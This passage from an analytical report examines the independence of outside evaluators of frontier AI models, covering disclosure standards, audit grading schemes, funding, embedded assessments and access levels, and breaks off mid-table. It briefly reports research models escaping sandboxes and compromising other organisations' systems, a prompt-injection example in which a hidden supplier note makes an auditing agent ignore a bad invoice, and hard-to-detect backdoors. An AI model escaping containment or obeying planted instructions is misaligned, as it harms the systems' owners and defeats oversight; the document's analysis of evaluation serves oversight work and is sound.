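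People involved in the project replied by pointing to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) then reviewed the standard on December 3 and found many gaps. The post opens with an invented case in which a man co-founds an AI company with his sister, and their father invests. The man gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation group with money from his father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity to replace his old shares. He also worries that a harsh report would end his invitations. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would identify any of these conflicts.

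The simplest objection concerns employment. The checklist question covers only people who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, so it misses an evaluator who left the developer or finished a consulting contract last month, or who has a job offer from it. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which requires authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. One researcher credited in METR's May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI among others, had recently left OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention it. The Forum could fix this defect by extending the question to past work within a set period and adding the words "or is discussing employment with".

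Bak-Coleman also objects that section 2.2 bars control by the developer under test but not by its rivals. OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, and the evaluator would only have to disclose OpenAI's stake. A rival's money could bias a report against the developer, and readers who look only for leniency would miss it. The nearest real case is Goodfire, which OpenAI named as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman adds that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and an investment in an early funding round often brings little control. American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology rules for medical guideline panels take a middle course between banning such ties and only disclosing them. A panelist with ties to a competing manufacturer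 can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

The objection about family is weaker in practice. Transluce's policy covers spouses and dependants but has no specific rule for siblings, parents or close friends, and the invented case involves a sister and a father. But every disclosure rule needs a limit, and requiring people to list their friends would be intrusive and impossible to enforce. A general question about close personal relationships with anyone who has a large stake in the developer would cover the worst cases.

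Donors' holdings are a bigger problem. Someone who owns shares in an AI company and pays for its evaluators has an interest in what they find. Transluce's published percentages cover only donors who worked for an AI developer when they gave. The 32% wouldn't include a donation from someone who had left the developer a week earlier with a large shareholding, or from an outside investor.

Every evaluator that wants to test a closed model again has a reason to stay on good terms with the model's developer. Better disclosure can't do much about this, because readers already know it. A right of access that the developer can't withdraw would help.

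The best defence of AEF-1 is that it imposes a general duty to disclose potential conflicts. A job offer from the developer is clearly relevant to an evaluation, so an honest evaluator should disclose it without being asked. Bak-Coleman claims only that no specific question would reveal it. But specific questions exist because people are bad at noticing their own conflicts, and a reader who sees reassuring answers may not look any further.

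### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment is a good test of these objections because Bak-Coleman uses it as an example. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the assessment, and METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman learned about the talks from disclosures METR published in the same report. METR had followed the general duty to disclose conflicts, although the checklist question did not cover job talks.

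So the example supports the complaint about the checklist but not a charge of concealment. But disclosure doesn't show whether the talks affected the work. The team amounted to only about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, so one person could have influenced the result a lot. Recusal would have removed the doubt, but the team would have lost a member.

| Part of independence | METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 |
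|---|---|
| Ownership and control | METR is a separate nonprofit |
| Financial interest | No payment, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| Staff ties | One evaluator in job talks with Anthropic, which METR disclosed |
| Choice of method | METR ran its own analyses, on data and interviews that Anthropic provided |
| Control of conclusions | METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold |
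| Freedom to publish | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| Ability to continue | METR needs Anthropic's consent for this kind of access |

METR had the least freedom in what it could publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

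The other objections apply to this assessment to different degrees. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, which would include Anthropic's rivals. Friendships remain a concern because of what METR has said about its staff. METR also had a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy so that it would get access in future, but it still told the public that most of the best evidence was missing and that Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold. This is some evidence that fear of losing access didn't decide METR's conclusions, but it is limited because outsiders can't see any criticism that METR softened or left out.

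### Grading an audit from 0 to 3

Someone who has to accept or reject an audit may want a single answer, which a table like the one above doesn't give. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a grading scheme for audits of AI agents, meaning systems that use tools and act with little supervision, including audits carried out by another AI agent. Each audit gets three marks from 0 to 3, and the lowest is its overall grade.

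| Mark | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators, who review themselves | Model, prompts, safety filters, tools and hosting | The system, since the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | The same organisation, through a second team in the same reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, with a different model version | The operator, host or provider, who control the logs |
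| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | At most a cloud host | The provider, but only by faking a record before signing it |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware behind the records |

The column on control covers what most people mean by independence. The other two marks are for problems that remain even if everyone is honest and nobody has a financial interest. An auditor that uses the same AI model as the system under audit will tend to miss the same faults. If the system's owner can rewrite the logs, even a scrupulous auditor may be checking a false record.

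Some of the rules are deliberately strict. If either side won't disclose its components, the audit scores at most 1 for shared components because, in the paper's words, "unknown is not independent". The evidence score is that of the weakest record the opinion relies on. A named human must sign the opinion. If a human redoes an essential check, that check scores 3 for shared components, since a person shares no software with the system.

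Suppose a company uses an AI agent to compare its purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flag mismatches, and hires an outside firm to audit the agent. The firm gets 2 for control because the company is paying it, and 2 for evidence because it works from signed logs in which any later change could be detected. But it does the checking with an agent built on the same model and tools, so it gets 0 for shared components, and the audit's overall grade is 0. If a supplier had hidden an instruction in a note that made the first agent ignore a bad invoice, the note could well have the same effect on the second.

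Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how often different audits would catch and report a fault that the agent had missed. They chose the inputs to this calculation rather than measuring them, so the percentages illustrate the argument and aren't evidence about real audits. The outside firm would catch and report the hidden instruction only 8.9% of the time, but it would catch and report log tampering 90% of the time, because signed records expose tampering whatever AI model the auditor uses. An agent that reviewed itself would catch neither, and both auditors would get an overall grade of 0.

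The lowest-mark rule is too harsh here for readers who worry mainly about tampering. Ghanem and Al-Bander defend the rule by imagining an adversary who wants an undeserved good report and can attack whichever point is weakest. The rule is right against such an adversary, since strong evidence won't help if the attacker targets the shared model instead. But many readers have a narrower question, and the mark that addresses it is more informative to them than the overall grade. A published grade should therefore always come with all three marks.

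The rule also assumes, without any guarantee, that a 1 for control is about as bad as a 1 for evidence. The paper acknowledges that splitting or merging a level on one scale would change grades even if the audits stayed the same. It gives an example in which control has the lowest mark but shared components do more damage in the model.

METR's assessment of Anthropic doesn't fit the scheme exactly because it covered the company's research as well as its AI systems. METR would get about 2 for control. It exceeds the description for that mark by being a separate organisation and taking no payment, but it had no enforceable right of access. It used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyse data, so its mark for shared components would be 0 or 1 unless people redid the essential checks. The evidence came from Anthropic's internal records, which would earn a 1, and from about fifteen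 interviews with its staff, which are closer to a 0. The overall grade would be 0 or 1.

An overall score of 0 would rate METR's work the same as a company's review of itself, which is unfair to an evaluator that publicly contradicted the company. The low mark for evidence is still informative because it reflects METR's limited means of checking whether Anthropic's records were complete, even though METR could interpret them independently.

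An evaluator would score a 3 for control only if someone other than the developer appointed and paid it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still "rely entirely" on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. "Entirely" is too strong, given the work of CAISI and AISI. But even a government institute needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release, unless the law gives it a right of access.

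A high grade doesn't make an audit good. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that a badly designed audit with top marks "buys only well-attested irrelevance".

### Who controls the computers

Some evaluators have no ties to a developer but still depend on others to run a test. Adan and colleagues developed the PAAI framework (Power, Access, Adequacy and Independence) to describe the position of such evaluators. *Power* has two parts. Design authority is the ability to decide what to test and how, from the definition of harm to the scoring. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. *Access* covers the terms on which others provide those resources, such as time limits and conditions on publication. *Adequacy* is whether the resources are good enough for the test. *Independence* is whether evaluators can choose their targets, publish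 freely, keep testing from one model to the next and run hostile tests without risking their access.

Depending on who has which kind of power, an evaluator ends up in one of four positions:

| Position | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Contributes data, labour or some tasks to a test that others design and run |
| Dependent innovation | Designs the test but can't run or sustain it without others |
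| Constrained independence | Designs the test and has at least partial control of the infrastructure, but lacks the resources to expand or sustain it |
| Execution without design | Runs a test that others designed |

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, and to the ten government institutes that took part in three international joint testing exercises. No evaluator in these cases that had design authority but no infrastructure authority achieved more than partial independence. Kenya's AI Safety Institute had even less control, and Adan and colleagues cite its role as an example of extractive collaboration. For a 2025 exercise on AI agents, its researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. They were credited as co-authors, but Singapore and the United Kingdom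 led the exercise and the main testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model.

Most of the institutes in the joint exercises came from rich countries, and there too the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models, so a shortage of resources in Africa isn't the whole explanation. The study relied on documents, however, and Adan and colleagues accept that the division of work doesn't show whether Kenya could have repeated the test by itself.

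The finding about partial independence is also less surprising given how PAAI defines independence. PAAI includes the ability to continue without risk to one's infrastructure, so an evaluator who relies on someone else's infrastructure could hardly score as fully independent. The study is more useful for showing how often evaluators rely on others' infrastructure and how easily a list of co-authors can hide it.

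Adan and colleagues made a coding decision that matters well beyond Africa. They treat a charitable grant as infrastructure under the evaluator's own control, provided that the funder can't withdraw it during the funded period, but they treat free credits from a developer as only partial control. That is sensible for a single project, because a developer can cut off credits at any time, while a grant already awarded is fairly safe. But an evaluator also needs the next grant, and Bak-Coleman would object that a donor with shares in AI companies may have a preference about who gets it.

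### The European definition

The European Union's AI Office may soon have to score outside evaluators of AI models. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable general-purpose models, and outside evaluators help with this work. In July 2026 the Office presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, from October, describes the evaluators the Office is looking for. Qualified evaluators have expertise in the relevant field, such as biology or cybersecurity, and the skills to evaluate systemic risks, and independent ones are free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence".

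It is better to score independence than to treat it as a yes or no, and sensible to assess qualification separately, because an evaluator can have one without the other. The experts suggested, among other things, changing the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The Office may still change its views.

Read literally, the phrase "the provider's" would not cover an evaluator influenced by the provider's competitor, which is the same gap Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. Operational influence will also be difficult to score. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it would score well on financial independence, but its most informative work on Anthropic depended on access that only Anthropic could give. If the Office marks evaluators down heavily for that dependence, the ones who have seen the most could get the worst scores.

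## Who pays evaluators and controls publication

A developer can influence an outside evaluation by paying for it or by reserving the right to approve the report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary mapping from 2026, links every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 165 by outsiders, or a little over two per card.

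The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some developers fund organisations that help evaluate their models. Funding comes from a small group of charities, companies and government bodies, and it is more concentrated among them than chance would produce, which is unsurprising in such a small field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the field as a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, plus a few government agencies, such as CAISI and AISI. One large funder's change of mind could therefore affect several evaluators at once, though concentrated funding doesn't prove influence.

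The mapping can include only ties that evaluators or funders disclose. It would miss a private consulting contract, a job offer or a donor's shares in an AI company, so the financial links between developers and evaluators are probably closer than it shows. It also leaves out tests that no system card cites, such as those CAISI runs after a model's release. A count of evaluations doesn't reflect their importance, since a quick check and months of work can each count as one.

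### How payment can bend findings without fraud

An honest evaluator can still produce a finding that suits the client. Suppose a developer can choose among five competent firms, some stricter than others. If it hires the most lenient, the published result will be lenient even though the firm reported what it believed.

The hope of another contract can affect an evaluator's judgement. Safety evaluations involve many close calls, such as whether a model that broke a rule was trying to get round it or had misunderstood it. An evaluator who wants to be hired again may decide more of these in the client's favour, perhaps without noticing. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Enron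 is an extreme case, and a single scandal can't show how often payment affects audits.

A client can also limit the scope of the work. If a developer commissions a test of hacking ability but not of sabotage, the report may be entirely accurate and still contain no information about sabotage. If the client reviews the report before publication, an evaluator who expects an argument over a harsh sentence may write a milder one, and a slow review can delay a critical report until after the model's launch.

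OpenAI has published some of its terms for third-party assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It says it offers all of them compensation, as direct payment, help with the cost of using its models, or both, though some decline. OpenAI never makes payment depend on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to favor the company, but it doesn't address how evaluators are chosen or their hope of repeat work.

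The same post includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts. One lets evaluators publish research from their work only with OpenAI's prior written approval and sets no limit on the grounds for refusal. Another defines confidential information to include the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement itself. An evaluator bound by that clause would need permission even to tell readers what restrictions it worked under. A third, looser excerpt exempts noncommercial research on publicly released versions of OpenAI's technology. It also ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, though the model may be obsolete by then.

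Developers can protect their secrets without approving an evaluator's whole report. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each participating developer. The developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Developers could still withhold facts, but this process gave them less opportunity to bargain over the wording.

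An evaluator that refuses fees may have other financial interests. Epoch AI invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. One benchmark score would hardly affect that portfolio, so these investments are a weak reason to doubt Epoch's tests of particular models. They are a somewhat better reason to be cautious about any conclusions it reaches on the prospects of the whole industry.

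### Evidence from factories and drug trials

The best evidence that payment arrangements change findings comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, a state in western India. Certain industrial plants there had to submit environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system, which made four changes:

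- auditors no longer competed for clients, because the researchers assigned them to plants at random
- a central pool paid them a fixed fee
- independent engineers re-measured a random sample of their readings
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit on airborne particles. Engineers also took measurements at these plants, and they put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to the new system attracting more honest people.

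Because the researchers assigned plants at random, this is strong evidence that the whole package worked. It is weaker evidence about payment alone, since the fear of re-measurement may have caused much of the effect. Some AI evaluations would be hard to check in this way, because although an engineer can rerun a benchmark, no instrument measures the probability that a model will sabotage its developer. Assigning auditors at random also requires enough roughly interchangeable auditors, and only a few organisations can test the most advanced models.

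The 80% figure is not a forecast for AI, because the old system in Gujarat was largely corrupt and there is no comparable evidence of corruption among AI evaluators. But the readings just below the limit are a warning for AI, because developers' safety policies also have thresholds. If a model crosses one, the developer may have to add expensive safeguards or delay a release, so a developer that pays for an evaluation has most to gain from a lenient judgement when its model is close to a threshold.

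Illinois has nevertheless passed a law, SB 315, that resembles the old Gujarat system. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as requiring large developers to "annually retain a third party" for an independent audit, so the developer presumably chooses and pays the auditor.

Medicine has much more data on sponsorship, but none of it comes from an experiment that changed who paid. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues in 2017. The review combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with and without industry sponsors. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). The estimate for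 reported harms was too imprecise to be useful.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on randomisation and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The bias may have come from choices that the usual quality checks don't cover, such as using a weak comparison drug or not publishing a disappointing trial. Some of the gap may not be bias, because companies have good reason to pay for trials of products they already expect to work.

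This evidence is most relevant to AI developers' own evaluations, since drug companies often design and run the studies they sponsor. The 27% figure can't be applied to AI, but the finding about quality checks probably can. A careful reader might find no fault in a sponsored evaluation's method and still miss a choice of question or comparison that favours the sponsor, such as OpenAI's use of a better prompt for GPT-4o than for rival models.

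### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access similar to that of its staff. According to Charnock and colleagues, the first such assessment took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's internal models had escaped a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

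In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access" too. On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, with more than 100 signatories, which sets five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and have full editorial control. They should have no other significant business with the developer, besides meeting the Forum's rules on ownership and payment.
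2. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the developer's staff.
3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms. Developers may redact only to protect a short list of interests, such as security and intellectual property, and only for a limited time. Evaluators should also be able to speak to the developer's board without a filter.
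4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that would survive such findings.
5. Access should match that of senior employees who do similar risk assessments, and include private conversations with staff.

Some signatories lead evaluation organisations that could gain work and influence from embedding, though everyone signed in a personal capacity. Academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell also signed.

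On the same day, Anthropic announced a deal that appears to break one of the conditions. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the consulting company Accenture will test models and safeguards, with its AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture, although Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

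Accenture already had a large commercial interest in Anthropic's success. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) described a partnership in which Accenture would train 30,000 consultants to increase adoption of Claude. That almost certainly counts as other significant business. In Accenture's favour, it knows how companies use AI, and a firm of its size depends less on any one client than a small evaluator would. But its consulting business would suffer if its evaluators found Claude unsafe for companies to use, and Arthur Andersen's size didn't protect it from a similar conflict.

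In October Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its embedded risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. METR refuses payment, which avoids the objection to Accenture. Working with several evaluators also brings Anthropic closer to meeting the Forum's condition on variety, although Anthropic still chose all of them.

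OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on November 16. Apollo Research is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models during training.

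Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work, and that seems right. The work may well make models safer, but its main purpose isn't to tell the public whether OpenAI's claims are true.

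Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but argued that it fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, that the assessors had narrow scopes and no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships. The best evidence on access comes from Transluce, one of the assessors, which says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

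### Confidentiality and the right to publish

Developers have serious reasons to keep some findings confidential. Anthropic argues that details of its safety work could help malicious actors, and that information about computing power or training is commercially sensitive. It would rather show such material to evaluators and let them publish their reasoned conclusions. OpenAI also reviews reports for factual accuracy. Its principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is sensible for flaws in safeguards, which attackers could exploit if they were published before the developer fixed them.

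Developers also have a less noble reason to restrict publication. As Charnock and colleagues point out, they may fear that evaluators will uncover improprieties that lead to lawsuits or bad publicity. This fear matters because developers embed evaluators voluntarily. If evaluators insisted on publishing everything, developers could refuse to let them in, and the public would learn even less.

Critics object to developers having a broad or permanent power to withhold information, though few want evaluators to publish everything. Charnock and colleagues propose detailed public reports at least every quarter, with a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. Evaluators would keep editorial control, so a developer couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Evaluators would also state whether the redactions were material to their conclusions.

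In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) worry more broadly that embedding evaluators on developers' terms could make it normal for evaluation to serve developers first, when the businesses that use AI and the general public also need it. They work for evaluation and consulting organisations, so they too have an interest in who gets this work. Still, developers currently decide most of what evaluators assess and can release.

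OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research are better than a general right of approval but still restrictive. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organisation's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. This right is a clear improvement on the contract excerpt that made the terms confidential.

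Evidence from conversations with staff is harder for Apollo to use. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find it in the records, Apollo may say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI block testimony about things nobody wrote down, and learning about those things is much of the reason for talking to employees.

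Transluce has accepted a stricter limit on publication. Its six-week pilot covers a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about internal-only models, however serious they are. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so someone with authority over the company can act on them. But the public won't see the results on models that outsiders can't otherwise test, even though access to such models is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators.

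Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and workspace. OpenAI also approves which of Transluce's staff take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Disagreements about redactions or access go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to OpenAI's executives and to a committee that Transluce describes as independent, though it belongs to OpenAI's foundation.

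Developers are right to want time for repairs and to keep dangerous technical details private. They have a much weaker case for banning all results about internal models, since an evaluator could often report that a model had deceived its overseers without revealing how OpenAI built it. Disclosing the restrictions helps readers judge how much evidence is missing, but not whether it would make the model look safer or more dangerous. An outside arbiter could settle disputes about publication more credibly than the developer.

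### Other ways to pay

If developers shouldn't choose and pay their own evaluators, someone else has to. Each of the main alternatives makes evaluators dependent on someone:

| Source of funding | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers together | The industry's continued support |
| Clearinghouse | A neutral body that assigns auditors | Developers, through fees | Government, and developers' willingness to join |
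| Public funding | Government | Taxpayers | Budgets and politics |
| Philanthropy | Usually the evaluator, which picks its own targets | Donors | Donors' priorities and investments |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be about $10–50 million for a top company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set criteria for assessors and pay them. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period and have a protected way to report interference. Anthropic's planned investment alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, so the contribution looks affordable for Anthropic.

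Pooled funding would make an evaluator less likely to lose a client over a harsh report. But Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, a body formed by the leading developers, to provide the initial funding. Even if a nonprofit ran the fund, it might avoid evaluators whom the whole industry dislikes, and companies could withdraw if contributions were voluntary.

The clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, because a neutral body would assign auditors as well as accredit them. But it would be a federal institution, and the proposal warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more open to partisan influence. The industry fees would also be opt-in, so an AI developer that feared a strict auditor could stay away from the clearinghouse, while the plants in Gujarat had to be audited.

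Governments could fund private evaluators or build their own expertise. *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, favours both. It suggests federal help with access, computing power, datasets and research, with government evaluators as a backstop for private ones. Public funding would free evaluators from commercial pressure but expose them to changes of government. It wouldn't guarantee access either. Anthropic, for example, reportedly left AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1.

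Philanthropic funding already exists, and it lets organisations such as METR refuse developers' fees. But Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small to support the field. Donors may also have their own interests, as with the Anthropic employees who give to Transluce.

A law that made audits compulsory and had auditors chosen neutrally would stop developers from avoiding strict evaluators, but no law passed so far does both. According to Kalkar and colleagues, California's SB 813 lets organisations be officially designated as independent verifiers but doesn't require developers to use them. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but developers will hire the auditors. The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months by a licensed organisation. Licensing could exclude incompetent evaluators, but a developer free to choose among the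 licensed ones could still pick the most lenient.

A clearinghouse with compulsory fees and audits would be the best of these options once there are enough qualified evaluators to assign. Until then, having several funders is safer than relying on one, because an evaluator that loses a donor or a contract over a critical report could continue its work. But a change in funding alone wouldn't have let METR publish the evidence Anthropic redacted, since METR took no payment from Anthropic. Any law or fund that pays for evaluations would also need to set the terms of publication.

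## How access and method limit an independent finding

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer and publishes whatever it likes can still produce weaker evidence than the developer does. Suppose a developer spends two months testing a model's hacking ability with software built for the purpose, while an outside evaluator gets a week and can only send prompts and read the answers. If the developer reports that the model can break into a company's network and the evaluator reports that it can't, the developer is probably right.

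If the evaluator had reported a break-in and the developer had not, the evaluator would probably be right. One genuine break-in shows that the model can break in, however short the test, but finding none is informative only to the extent that the search was thorough. Poor access and lack of time therefore most weaken reassuring findings, which developers have the most reason to quote.

Sometimes outsiders have no access at all. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz credited the companies for reporting this but pointed out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes third-party assessments as a complement to internal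 ones. That view suits its members, but it also fairly describes what outsiders can do with the access they usually get.

### Depth of access and time

Evaluators distinguish three levels of access to a model. With *black-box* access, they can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and often lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. With *white-box* access, they can see and change everything inside the model, including its activations (the numbers it computes as it works).

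*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains why depth of access matters. Nobody can try every prompt, so a black-box result depends heavily on which prompts the evaluator thought of. A backdoor, hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, is very hard to find this way. Evaluators who can train the model further can bring out abilities it normally hides or refuses to use, which gives them a more reliable upper limit on what it can do.

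The time evaluators get also limits what they can find. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week in 2025, and METR got ten business days with Mythos 5.1, half the Code's figure. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they can't design new tests or rerun failed ones.

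More of one kind of access rarely makes up for a lack of another. An evaluator with only a week can't read hundreds of pages of internal documents, and one with all the training data may still miss a backdoor without access to the model's internals.

### Access levels for the EU Code of Practice

The Code requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. It mentions three standards a company could meet: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed an access level for each. They don't say what evaluators must take on trust, so the entries in that column follow from what each level withholds.

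| Level | What the evaluator sees | What it must take on trust | What it may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (best practice) | Black-box access to several versions, including one without safety training; written reasoning; the system prompt; details of safeguards; at least 20 business days | The developer's outline of its training data and assertions about its own test results | The model has, or doesn't have, obvious vulnerabilities |
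| AL2 (state of the art) | Also grey-box access, with further training, word probabilities and the responses of safety filters; detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | The outline of the training data, and the results behind the developer's descriptions | How capable the model is under targeted testing, and how well its safeguards resist attack |
| AL3 (more innovative) | Also white-box access, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts; more than 20 business days | That the records are complete | The most accurate estimate of the model's limits, and whether the developer's reported results hold up |

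AL1 might suit a minor update, while AL2 might suit a model with a large jump in capability. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now without much security risk, by letting evaluators work through a controlled interface without handing over the model. AL3 carries more risk, because someone who can see a model's internals may be able to reconstruct parts of it.

Charnock and colleagues matched these levels to the Code using their own interpretation, and they accept that others could read it differently. They also worked from public information, which may not reflect the access developers give. Even so, the starting point was low on this scale, since a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be too short to meet AL1, whatever else the access included.

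Outside evaluators' access has improved a little since January. No developer then appeared to have given them more than 20 business days, and none had let them try white-box methods on a closed model. Apollo Research's four-month stay at OpenAI is far longer, and Goodfire's work there on models' inner workings suggests that white-box access is beginning too.

### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal led by Miles Brundage, grades audits by how much confidence they can support. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to a company's safety and security practices as well as its models. At the higher levels, auditors rely less on the company's own claims and examine more of the company.

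| Level and duration | What the auditor sees | What it must take on trust | What it may conclude, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
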